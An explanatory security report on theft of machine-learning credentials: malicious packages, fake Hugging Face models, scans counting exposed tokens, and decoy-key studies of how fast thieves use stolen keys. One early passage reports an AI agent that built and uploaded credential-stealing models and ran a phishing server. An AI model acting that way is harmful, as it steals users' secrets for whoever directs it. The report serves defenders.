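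The bait targeted people who work with AI, but the infostealer sought the kinds of data commonly stolen from home computers. NHIMG, a site about the security of machine identities, lists saved browser data, session cookies, tokens and wallet files. Another NHIMG summary also lists the chat service Discord, the file-transfer program FileZilla, SSH, VPNs (private network connections) and screenshots.

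On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found two stealers on Hugging Face that targeted machine-learning systems much more closely. JFrog's researchers published their investigation as "The Agent That Robbed Itself", and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the models. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

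The first model was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama. Its main malicious code ran when a user loaded the model with a setting that allows code included with a model to run. Some genuine models need this setting, so users may be used to turning it on. The code collected environment variables, the Kubernetes service account token, and details of the machine, including its graphics processors. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token included with the model.

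Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained no weights. Its code looked for stored models, the folder where Hugging Face's software keeps downloads, and the settings of two databases and a messaging system. JFrog thought this combination resembled one particular platform for running models. Hugging Face's login tool also keeps its token in a cache folder, so a search there might find one, although ThreatRoundup doesn't list the token among the targets.

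Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### How the targets compare

In the table, "yes" means the analyses above name the category. "Possible" means the secret could have been inside something broader that the malware took or opened, such as environment variables, general files or a browser session. A dash means only that the descriptions above give no reason to include the category.

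| Category | torchtriton, 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | Hugging Face models, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| SSH keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cloud credentials | Possible | Yes | Possible | Yes | Possible |
| Kubernetes credentials | Possible | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
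| Release-pipeline secrets | Possible | Yes | – | Yes | Possible |
| Database credentials | Possible | Yes | – | Possible | Yes |
| Browser passwords or cookies | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Language-model provider keys | Possible | Possible | Possible | Yes | Possible |
| Hugging Face or tracker tokens | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

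The fake Privacy Filter is this section's example of an ordinary infostealer. Such programs mainly target the browser because that is where most people's accounts are. The malicious packages mainly target environment variables and credential files, which also exist on servers where nobody opens a browser. The October release of LiteLLM targeted all of these, so it was dangerous on both laptops and gateways.

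People create and manage their Hugging Face tokens and tracker keys on websites, so a thief with a valid session cookie might be able to open the same pages and make a new token. The owner's credentials files would show no sign of this. Anyone cleaning up after an ordinary infostealer should therefore check each account's token list for ones they don't recognise.

The table gives little support to the idea that thieves mostly hunt for AI keys. Only the October release clearly targeted provider keys, and the November models targeted a type of machine as much as a type of key. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, and different people may have been behind them. A "possible" in the table calls for the same response from a defender as a "yes", because the attacker gets a tracker key stored in an environment variable either way.

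### What the code leaves open

The code shows what kinds of secrets the malware looked for, but an infected machine may not have had them. A build server rarely has a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, and a new laptop may have no cloud key. Even if the malware found a secret, a firewall may have stopped it from sending the secret out, and the attackers may never have used what they received.

Attackers may also have taken more than the code shows. Both the March and October releases of LiteLLM could download further programs from the attackers' servers. Analysts can examine such a program only if they obtain a copy, and the attackers can change it at any time or send different ones to different victims. The published lists are therefore best read as a minimum of what the malware looked for.

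Victims have trouble finding out which credentials were taken. The March malware encrypted the data it collected before sending it, so that only the attackers could read it. A company that had recorded all its network traffic could see that data had left but not which keys were in it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) offered scripts that search automated build systems for the bad releases, but these show only whether a release was present. Datadog therefore tells owners to assume that every credential the affected program could have reached was stolen.

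Researchers rarely see what one of these collectors brings back, but they could in the November case. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the results to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers could read them. The results included the agent's OpenAI key, database login and task list. JFrog learned from the task list that the agent was also running a phishing server.

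## Counts of exposed and stolen keys

Researchers can tell from malware's code which keys its authors wanted, but not how many they got. To estimate the number, researchers search public code for keys published by accident, count downloads of malicious packages, and study infostealer logs. None of these methods directly measures how many machine-learning keys criminals hold. A thief may never notice a published key, and a malicious package may be downloaded to a machine that has no keys.

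### Lasso's search in 2023

The best-known count of exposed Hugging Face tokens dates from November 2023, when the security startup Lasso searched public repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face for text in the format of a Hugging Face token. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how the researchers tested each match by submitting it to a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner. If the token worked, the service returned the owner's name and email address, the organisations the owner belonged to, and the token's permissions.

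They found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* mistakenly describes the 655 users as organisations. The number of organisations is high partly because a token carries its owner's memberships, so one exposed token can add five organisations to the total if its owner belongs to five.

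The researchers confirmed the write permission by creating a test model in the organisation that publishes Meta's Llama. They could also have copied more than 10,000 private models and altered 14 popular datasets.

Every token in Lasso's count worked, which makes the count more reliable than many larger ones. It is still a minimum, because the researchers used the two sites' own search functions, which cover little of what people have deleted or overwritten, and couldn't see private repositories or laptops. They also couldn't tell whether anyone else had found the tokens first.

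Hugging Face revoked the tokens that Lasso reported. It also closed a gap that let organisation-owned tokens, an older kind it had already retired, still read private repositories. Lasso had used one of these to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face told TechTarget that it was working on finer permissions for business customers and, with GitHub, on keeping valid tokens out of public code.

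Hugging Face made more changes in 2024, after someone gained access to the secrets it stores for Spaces, the apps people run on its site. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company removed organisation tokens and improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. Nobody outside the company knows how many secrets the intruder took. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the disclosure shows access to the store but doesn't establish that every secret in it was taken.

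Hugging Face now scans everything users upload to public repositories and emails them if it finds a working secret. For Enterprise organisations, it also revokes its own tokens automatically when they appear in public. Other users have to act on the email themselves.

### Leading AI companies

In 2025, Wiz searched for many kinds of secret at the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. Lasso had searched for only one kind of token but had not limited its search to particular companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a much deeper search than Lasso's, covering old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, logs of automated jobs and the personal accounts of people connected with each company. The researchers found and verified at least one secret at 65% of the companies.

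One company, which Wiz doesn't name, left a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company also exposed several Weights & Biases keys, which revealed the training data for many private models.

The 65% is a share of companies, so a firm with one forgotten key counts the same as a firm with fifty. It also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched. One company with a leak had no public repositories, only 14 members on GitHub whose accounts Wiz could check. A search limited to official company repositories would have missed some of these secrets and produced a lower percentage. Readers cannot apply the figure to university laboratories, which were not on the list.

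Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach them or got no reply, so some of the keys may have kept working long after Wiz found them.

Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* describes a looser search from earlier that year, which scanned thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of working secrets. Notebooks leaked more secrets than any other type of file, and the three most common secrets in them were for Hugging Face, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Weights & Biases. Keys for Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker, were the most common secrets in shell scripts and in YAML files, which often store settings.

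Some developers had loaded the key from an environment variable, as guides recommend, and then displayed their settings to check them. The notebook saved the displayed key along with the code.

Wiz selected repositories by how active their developers were and kept the details private. It acknowledges that the study was not systematic, so the ranking may not hold across GitHub. But the researchers had not set out to find machine-learning projects, so the prominence of these two services is more significant. Of the secrets that could affect a company, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, which may never be scanned by the employer.

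### GitGuardian's annual count

GitGuardian works on a far larger scale, scanning new commits across public GitHub. Its 2026 report counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Exposed Weights & Biases keys increased by 114%, while GitGuardian describes the number for Hugging Face as stable. Without totals for the two services, these growth rates don't show which service has more exposed keys.

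Some of the growth reflects more activity, since public commits rose 43% in 2025 and the number of developers making them rose by a third. Some of it may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors that year, many of them for AI services. Keys that its software once labelled "generic" can now be counted as AI keys, which can raise the AI total even if developers are no more careless than before.

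GitGuardian's totals for all kinds of secret have a similar problem. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites the company's earlier figure for 2024 as 23,770,171. The 28.65 million found in 2025 would be about 21% more, but GitGuardian reports a 34% increase, which implies a 2024 total of only about 21.4 million. The company may have recounted 2024 under newer rules. The discrepancy makes the trend less certain than the exact totals suggest.

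The count also includes any secret the software recognises, whether or not the secret works. GitGuardian tested 24,008 secrets from the configuration files that connect AI assistants to outside tools, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. It has no test for many services, so it can't give a similar percentage for all the secrets it finds.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

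### Why most matches are not working keys

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the apparent keys on about 10 million websites worked. They ran TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner, on the code that each site sends to a visitor's browser, then checked each suspected key for 14 services with its provider. Of about 2 million candidates, they found 1,748 working keys, or 0.09%.

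That percentage is so low mostly because the scanner's rule for GitHub tokens also matches the random-looking identifiers that websites use for tracking and for naming files. This rule produced about 1.9 million of the candidates, and a similar rule for the web services company Cloudflare produced another 45,000. Among the other twelve services, 1,609 of 7,518 candidates worked, or about 21%.

| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share working |
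| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | Under 0.1% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | Under 0.1% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 18% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Stripe (payments) | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram (messaging) | 219 | 186 | 85% |

For services with a distinctive key format, such as OpenAI and AWS, most of the matches that failed testing were real keys that somebody had already revoked or replaced. The discount needed to estimate working keys from a count of matches therefore depends on the mix of services and how each pattern works. The researchers did not test Hugging Face or Weights & Biases keys.

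### Apps and datasets on model hubs

Two newer scans looked at model hubs themselves. For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. They scanned the apps for secrets and found 3,418 distinct tokens written into 4,846 of them. Private cryptographic keys were the most common type, with 662, and another 125 tokens were Hugging Face keys.

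Apps with hard-coded tokens made up about 0.5% of the total. Most of the tokens were in source code on Hugging Face, which the company's own scanner already covers, so the scanner evidently misses some. Others were in the source code of ModelScope apps or in container images. One app published by the Replicate team's official account had a Hugging Face token in its image, and the same token was in the images of 76 other apps. Counting affected apps would give 77 leaks, although revoking one token would fix them all.

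These tokens are matches found by a scanner, which are weaker evidence than Lasso's successful logins. The researchers checked another of their results by hand. Their software had flagged 936 apps that seemed to print secrets into publicly readable logs. They examined 500 of these and confirmed 94, so about 176 of the 936 would be real at that rate. Many of the false alarms were apps that printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed the key only when a request failed.

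Truffle Security ran a larger scan, this time of datasets. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports that the company processed about 187 million files from Hugging Face's public datasets and tested what it found with the providers. It identified 221,303 distinct working secrets in 6,003 datasets. They included:

- 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 could administer an organisation
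- 11,496 keys for AI providers
- 8,557 keys for Google Cloud service accounts
- 3,343 AWS keys
- 349 GitHub personal access tokens

Most of the owners had leaked a key on GitHub, on a web page or in a conversation with a chatbot, and someone else had later collected that text into a training dataset. Of the Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, about 700 entered datasets this way, and 63 came from people who had uploaded their own token by mistake.

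Dataset authors copy from each other. One key that somebody had pasted into ChatGPT appeared in 1,131 datasets. Truffle Security counted each key only once, so this copying doesn't inflate its total, but it does make a leak almost impossible to clean up without revoking the key.

A working key may give access to very little. Only 907 of the 3,343 AWS keys could list the account's storage buckets. Many of the database logins belonged to tutorials and hobby projects. The median MongoDB database held 2.8 megabytes, but one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data.

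Ayrey also estimates what thieves could spend with the 742 OpenAI keys and 26 Anthropic keys in the data. If each account allows $100 a month, they could spend about $920,000 a year. He calls this a minimum, because some accounts have much higher limits. But actual losses could easily be lower, because the estimate assumes that every account can pay up to its limit every month and that no owner notices for a year.

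| Scan | Where researchers looked | Result | Standard of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasso, 2023 | GitHub and Hugging Face | 1,681 Hugging Face tokens | Every token worked |
| Wiz, 2025 | GitHub accounts linked to leading AI companies | Leaks at 65% of companies | At least one verified secret per company |
| GitGuardian, 2026 | New public GitHub code in 2025 | 1,275,105 secrets for AI services | Recognised by software |
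| Gu and colleagues, 2026 | Public apps on three hubs | 3,418 tokens of all kinds, 125 for Hugging Face | Recognised by software |
| Truffle Security | Public datasets on Hugging Face | 221,303 secrets of all kinds, 787 for Hugging Face | Every secret worked |

Adding these results together would count some keys more than once, since a token leaked on GitHub can also be in a dataset. Lasso and Truffle Security searched different places with different tools, so their counts of 1,681 and 787 exposed Hugging Face tokens do not show that the number fell.

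### How many people downloaded LiteLLM

Public scans count keys that anyone can find, while download counts are used to estimate theft by malware. In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions, more than twice the 46,996 counted by FutureSearch, the company whose researcher Callum McMahon reported the malware.

| Account | Time the files were available | Downloads | Downloads per minute |
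| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 | About 780 |
| FutureSearch, March | 46 minutes | 46,996 | About 1,020 |
| Wiz, October | 1 hour 44 minutes | About 49,000 | About 470 |

The March figures differ mainly because they cover periods of different lengths. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* uses PyPI's public download logs for 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, while PyPI's count covers a period more than three times as long. Downloads per minute are fairly similar in the two accounts.

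It is unclear from the published accounts why the periods differ. If the first upload was at 10:39, as FutureSearch and LiteLLM's developers say, PyPI's figure would put the quarantine at 13:11. If PyPI quarantined the package at 11:25, the same figure would put the first upload at 08:53. LiteLLM gives the period as about 40 minutes but warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00, and its scripts for checking automated jobs cover the time from 08:00.

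PyPI's figures deserve more weight because PyPI runs the service, carried out the quarantine and published its timeline later than FutureSearch, which wrote the day after the attack. Many readers have probably seen only the lower figures, though. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), for example, reported over 40,000 downloads and a quarantine within about 40 minutes. A company that checks its records only for those 40 minutes could miss an infection. Checking from 08:00 to 16:00 covers all the published times.

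The October figure is Wiz's count for version 1.107.0 of the package, so it may leave out people who started one of the infected container images.

### Why a download is not an infected machine

PyPI's logs record requests for files, so every repeated build and every retried installation can add another download.

Downloads by mirrors, which are servers that copy everything on PyPI, probably explain little of the LiteLLM total, although a contributor to the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* objected that news reports about malware often ignore them. Of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8, FutureSearch found that the installer pip made 23,142, the newer installer uv made 8,901, and other programs made 421.

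FutureSearch overstates the number of infections when it treats the 23,142 pip downloads as 23,142 infected environments. The logs don't show whether one system installed the package repeatedly or several systems installed it once each. FutureSearch also counted 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, whose malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, so many of those installations may have done no harm.

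Download counts can also understate the damage. If someone built a container image with the infected library during the attack, every machine that later started the image would run the library without contacting PyPI. Some companies distribute packages internally from their own copies, so one recorded download could supply a whole office.

Some people also installed LiteLLM without choosing it, because other packages required it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that require LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed a malicious version to be installed. McMahon's own computer was infected when he used the code editor Cursor to start a tool that needed the library. He noticed because a mistake in the malware made it launch copies of itself until the machine froze. Without that mistake, the infection might have lasted much longer and the number of downloads might have been much higher.

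### From an infected machine to a working key

The self-spreading program Shai-Hulud 2 provides the best data on this step, because it posted the stolen secrets on GitHub, where researchers could examine them. GitGuardian studied the data from 6,943 machines:

| What GitGuardian counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Infected machines | 6,943 |
| Copies of secrets | 294,842 |
| Distinct secrets | 33,185 |
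| Distinct secrets that still worked | At least 3,760 |

This is about one working secret for every two machines, but the number of secrets per machine varied widely. GitGuardian found more than 100 secrets on 5% of the machines. It gives the share with more than ten as about 30% in its annual report and 44% elsewhere. On average, each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one file would rarely have kept the secret from the malware.

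This ratio is not a sound basis for estimating the number of working secrets from the 119,000 LiteLLM downloads (it would give about 64,000), because nobody knows how many machines those downloads reached. The two attacks also affected different developers and targeted different data, and 59% of the machines in the Shai-Hulud 2 data were automated build servers. A build server may hold only a powerful key for publishing software, while a researcher's laptop may hold keys for five services.

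GitHub tokens were the largest group of working secrets, with 1,071 across three types. GitGuardian's published breakdown has no figure for Hugging Face or Weights & Biases keys, which could be absent or too few to list.

Thieves also don't use every key they steal. A September report by PyPI (2025) described attackers who altered automated jobs on GitHub to steal publishing tokens. They obtained some but apparently never used them on PyPI, which then cancelled all the affected tokens.

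Lists of victims count organisations instead of machines. In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK published one with more than 2,500 organisations. Such a number can't be compared with a download count, because a company with a thousand infected machines adds one name to the list, just as a company with one does. A name alone also doesn't show which keys the thieves took or whether those keys still worked.

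### Infostealer logs

An infostealer packages the data from each infected computer into a set of files that criminals call a log. A typical log contains the passwords saved in the browser, the website addresses they belong to, cookies, and details of the computer. The malware's operators sell logs individually on criminal markets, often for around ten dollars, or sell subscriptions to private channels that release them in bulk. A buyer can search the logs for a particular company's login page.

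Security companies collect logs from the same markets and count the accounts in them. In June 2023, one of them, Group-IB, reported finding saved ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices in logs traded over the previous year. Most published counts for AI services cover chatbots and don't show how many logs contain a Hugging Face or Weights & Biases login. A chatbot password is also not an API key, although the same account may let its holder create one.

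These counts can overstate the number of usable logins. Sellers repackage old logs as new, so the same login can appear several times. The owner may have changed the password since the infection, or the site may require a second factor. Security companies can't normally try the passwords, because logging in to a stranger's account would itself be an intrusion, so they know less about whether these logins work than Lasso knew about the tokens it found.

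Old infostealer logs can still be dangerous, as the 2024 thefts from Snowflake's customers showed. Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. That spring, criminals copied data from many of its customers' accounts and demanded money. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found no evidence that the thieves had broken into Snowflake's own systems. They had logged in with customers' passwords, which infostealers had collected from other computers.

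The oldest infection that Mandiant linked to a password used in the thefts dated from November 2020, more than three years before the thefts. At least 79.7% of the accounts that the thieves used had previously exposed credentials. The affected accounts had no second factor, and some owners had not changed their passwords in years. Mandiant and Snowflake told roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

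A count of computers newly infected in 2024 would have missed every password stolen in earlier years. A count of recent logs or a scan of public code would also miss a Hugging Face password stolen from a student's browser years ago, even if that student is now an engineer with access to a company's models.

### What is known about machine-learning tokens

The most reliable counts are of Hugging Face tokens. Lasso found 1,681 working tokens in 2023, and Truffle Security more recently found 787 in datasets alone. Each count is a minimum for the places searched. Nobody has published the total number of Hugging Face tokens in use, so the share that has been exposed can't be calculated.

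The counts do give some indication of how much access people give their tokens, which Hugging Face's documentation doesn't cover. About 39% of the tokens in Lasso's count had write access, as did 30% of those in Truffle Security's. Around 9% of the tokens in Truffle Security's count could administer an organisation. People who leak tokens may also be less careful about permissions, so the share among all tokens could be lower. Still, a thief with a few dozen working Hugging Face tokens could reasonably expect some of them to allow changes to models.

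Less is known about Weights & Biases keys. Wiz found them among the most common working secrets in notebooks, and GitGuardian found that the number of exposed keys more than doubled in a year, but neither finding gives a usable total. Leaks can be serious, as when employees' keys revealed training data at the AI company, but that single case can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

Thefts from researchers' own machines remain the least measured. The Hugging Face login tool saves its token in a hidden folder that people rarely upload, so public scans will seldom find it, but malware on the machine can read it. No published count shows whether the number of tokens stolen this way is smaller or much larger than the number exposed in public.

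## How soon stolen keys are used, and for what

A thief may try a stolen key within seconds, sell it or never look at it. Counts of exposed and stolen keys don't show which, so the evidence comes from experiments and investigations of real thefts. In the experiments, researchers leave working but harmless keys where thieves will find them, then record who tries them. In the fastest one, a thief tried a key ten seconds after taking it. After real thefts, incident responders, the specialists companies call in after a break-in, search the victims' logs. They saw the first tests within hours of the March 2026 thefts.

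Nearly all of this evidence concerns AWS keys. Nobody appears to have published a planted-key experiment with Hugging Face or Weights & Biases tokens, so it is not publicly known how quickly thieves try those tokens.

### How a decoy key works

To make a decoy, a researcher creates a real AWS key with almost no permissions. When a thief checks the key, AWS confirms that it is valid, but it refuses the thief's other requests. Each attempt to use the key sends the researcher an alert. If the researcher plants a different key in each location, the alert also shows where the thief found it.

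The person who steals a secret may use it from a different machine. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild*, a 2023 paper on decoy buckets, describes one way to link the theft to the later use. The researchers left a document containing a password in their decoy buckets and changed the password every hour. When someone later tried a password, the researchers could look up which network address had downloaded it.

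Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, recommended AWS keys as decoys because attackers want them and owners can easily make them harmless. Real keys also turn up almost anywhere, from laptops to old chat messages, so a decoy doesn't look out of place. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me, 2024) lists 11 earlier posts about leaking keys on purpose, all of which used AWS keys. A Hugging Face token gives access to different things, so thieves may be slower to try one or may not try it at all.

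### Keys left in public places

Two studies compared many hiding places for keys and got contradictory results. Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari put one decoy AWS key in each of 13 places, according to prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, a translated copy of the study. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarised the results. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports a similar test by Clutch Security.

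| Where the key was | First use, Cybenari | First use, Clutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | About 2 minutes | A few minutes |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Under a minute | Never |
| PyPI | About 2 minutes | Several hours |
| Pastebin (shared text) | About an hour | Several hours |
| Docker Hub (container images) | About 7 days | A few minutes |
| GitLab | Never | 1 to 5 days |

The studies' results agree for GitHub but are nearly opposite for npm and Docker Hub. Ben Ari had only one key in each place, so each of his results depends on whether a single scanner happened to find that key. Neither list is a good guide to which places are safe.

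Keys on GitHub may be stolen so quickly because GitHub publishes a live feed of activity in public repositories, which anyone can watch for new secrets. GitHub delays the feed slightly to give its own secret detection a head start. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* reports that no one touched a key left on GitLab for a week, and suggests that thieves prefer GitHub because of the feed and because more people publish code there.

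Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which put one key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made each repository public for a set period between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The earliest use came after 6 minutes, and most first uses came after about 8. No outsider used the 15 keys that were public for only 60 seconds. Codatus has an interest in the result because it is developing a product that warns teams when private repositories become public.

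Outsiders used the keys 139 times, and 126 of those uses came from one operation on two network addresses. For a day, it only checked with AWS whether the keys worked. Of the 139 uses, 38 came after Codatus had made the repository private again. Another eight came from a machine running the scanner TruffleHog. Only the remaining five, all from one machine, went beyond checking the key and tried to list the account's computers and databases. These three sources reached 32, 8 and 2 repositories, so outsiders used at most 42 of the 75 keys.

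The study's author, peternovakdev, wrote in a forum discussion that someone was evidently polling GitHub's public feed and scanning whatever appeared. The six minutes therefore mostly measure how long a repository takes to reach the feed and how often scanners check it.

Keys with some real permissions show more of what thieves want. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes a test in which the security company Entro left such AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Thieves first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. One thief checked how much the account was spending, and another listed the AI models it could use. Thieves then tried hundreds of times to run models, but Entro had blocked this. Cabra believes that some of the thieves worked by hand, because their requests appeared to come from a Firefox browser. This is weak evidence, since a program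 can identify itself as any browser.

Thieves used the keys in Clutch's test to enter an isolated environment, where they looked around and tried to gain wider permissions and use the company's computing power.

### Keys on decoy servers

When a key leaks publicly, the time to first use includes the time it takes someone to find the key. Malware has already found the key when it sends it to the thief, so the interval between taking a key and using it is a closer match for theft by malware. Two studies in 2026 measured this interval with decoy servers that looked misconfigured and gave AWS keys to anyone who requested the right file.

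CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) covers five days in May. Thieves tried six keys about 30 to 105 seconds after taking them. They tried a seventh after 37 minutes, perhaps because it had waited in a queue. One thief began with an identity check, then spent six minutes testing whether the key gave access to storage, email and notifications. AWS usually delivers its activity log 5 to 15 minutes after a request, so an owner who relied on the log would have learned about most of this after it was over.

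In several cases, the machine that used the key had never contacted the decoy server, so it must have received the key from another machine. CyberDesserts sees this as a sign that keys circulate between parties, but one operator with two machines would explain a 30-second handover at least as well. A group of machines on Microsoft's cloud was still testing one of the keys at least 17 hours after CyberDesserts shut the server down.

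*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026), an account of a small group of decoy servers, describes the fastest use of stolen keys. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of temporary AWS credentials. Within ten seconds, the thief tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating model. AWS refused all 19 requests. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another set and made the same kind of request, also after ten seconds. A separate operator made 34 requests in one second to test whether the credentials could send email and text messages.

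Visitors took 52 sets of credentials in six days, but hrbrmstr can't tell whether the machines that targeted AI models belonged to one person or several. Those machines also requested files where coding assistants and other programs store OpenAI and Anthropic keys. The servers exposed only AWS credentials, so the study doesn't show what the thieves would have done with OpenAI or Anthropic keys. None of the file names hrbrmstr lists are for Hugging Face or Weights & Biases.

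OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a study of a decoy server for AI agents between May and July 2026. Of the roughly 1,000 sources that reached the server, 24 actively exploited it, and 19 of those looked for credentials. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account, in two cases to run AI models.

For *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, Wiz set up decoy copies of LiteLLM and other AI services and watched intruders break into them. Wiz doesn't report how many intruders came or how soon, but it does describe what they did first. On LiteLLM, they read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory and queried the gateway for the name of the model behind it. Wiz thinks the answer helped them choose between stealing the provider's key, running models through the gateway and leaving. Intruders on several of the decoys installed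 cryptocurrency miners.

### What responders saw in March and October 2026

Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* gives the best account of a real theft, following the secrets stolen through Trivy, LiteLLM and other hijacked tools in March 2026. The thieves began testing secrets on 19 March, hours after their malware appeared in Trivy. They used TruffleHog, which sends each secret to its provider to check whether it works.

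Wiz saw the thieves test AWS keys, Microsoft Azure secrets and tokens for other online services that it doesn't name. They may also have tested Hugging Face tokens, since Truffle Security has done so in its own scans.

In the fastest cases, TeamPCP started mapping victims' AWS accounts about a day after stealing the keys. Wiz wrote "as quickly as 24 hours after the initial theft", while SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Moves From OSS to AWS Environments* says the mapping came within 24 hours of the keys being validated. The group listed users, roles, computers, databases, buckets and the contents of secrets stores, and paid special attention to containers.

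The thieves then copied data from buckets, secrets stores and databases. They used stolen GitHub tokens to copy private repositories in bulk and to run their own code in victims' automated jobs, where it could probably read those jobs' secrets. Judging by Wiz's list of network addresses, the copying from GitHub seems to have begun before the mapping in AWS. The first address used to test secrets appeared at 18:47 UTC on 19 March, and one that Wiz connects only with copying from GitHub appeared about six hours later. Copying may have begun earlier, because another address, active from the first evening, was used for several purposes, including copying from GitHub.

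Martin reports that in October the thieves were testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the infected LiteLLM release was uploaded, to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. The time between theft and testing could have been shorter, because someone who installed the package just before PyPI removed it would have lost their keys less than three hours before the tests. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

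A large infection doesn't always lead to a rush of logins. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a review of the first half of 2026, reports that North Korean hackers who hijacked the JavaScript library axios in March reached more of Wiz's customers than any single TeamPCP attack. Their malware installed a backdoor on each machine but didn't collect secrets automatically, and Wiz saw little activity afterwards.

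### Keys that thieves use later or pass on

Wiz's review also found that most of the activity after TeamPCP's thefts came late. Some tokens stolen in May were used weeks later in manual break-ins to steal data. Wiz believes different groups were behind these break-ins. It doesn't explain why, and a group can change its tools and addresses, so the attribution is less certain than the delay.

The evidence that groups work together is firmer. TeamPCP and the extortion group Lapsus$ jointly offered GitHub's internal repositories for sale for more than $50,000. Lapsus$ also extorted a company that attackers had first entered with a key from a TeamPCP theft. According to SecurityWeek, the ransomware group Vect claimed on a criminal forum to be TeamPCP's partner, but criminals have reasons to exaggerate such claims.

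Australian police have since charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, but other groups may still have copies of the stolen keys.

The interval between theft and use varies from hours to months, even among incidents connected with the same few tools:

| Theft or exposure | Later use | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware in Trivy, 19 March 2026 | Thieves test secrets | Hours |
| Malware in Trivy, 19 March 2026 | Thieves publish infected LiteLLM releases | At most 5 days |
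| Malware in LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | Thieves publish infected Telnyx releases | At most 3 days |
| Malware in LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | Thieves test AWS keys for access to AI models | At most about 4.5 hours |
| TeamPCP thefts, May 2026 | Probably other groups break in to steal data | Weeks |
| LiteLLM's own key, published by mistake in May 2026 | An attacker uses it to get GitHub tokens | About 5 months |

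The last row comes from Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, and from Martin, who adds that the company had noticed the mistake and removed the file without revoking the key. An owner who finds no strange logins in the week after a theft can't conclude that the thieves missed the key or lost interest in it.

### Why experiments and logs give different times

Planted keys are used within seconds or minutes, while responders report intervals of hours or longer. This difference does not show that people who steal keys with malware are slower to use them than people who find keys by scanning the internet.

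Most planted keys sit in public, where automated scanners find them, so the experiments mainly measure how scanners work. A malware operator who receives files from thousands of machines may need time to sort them. On the other hand, responders can report only the first use they see. Wiz knows about its own customers and the victims it contacted, so a thief could have tested another company's keys earlier without Wiz learning of it.

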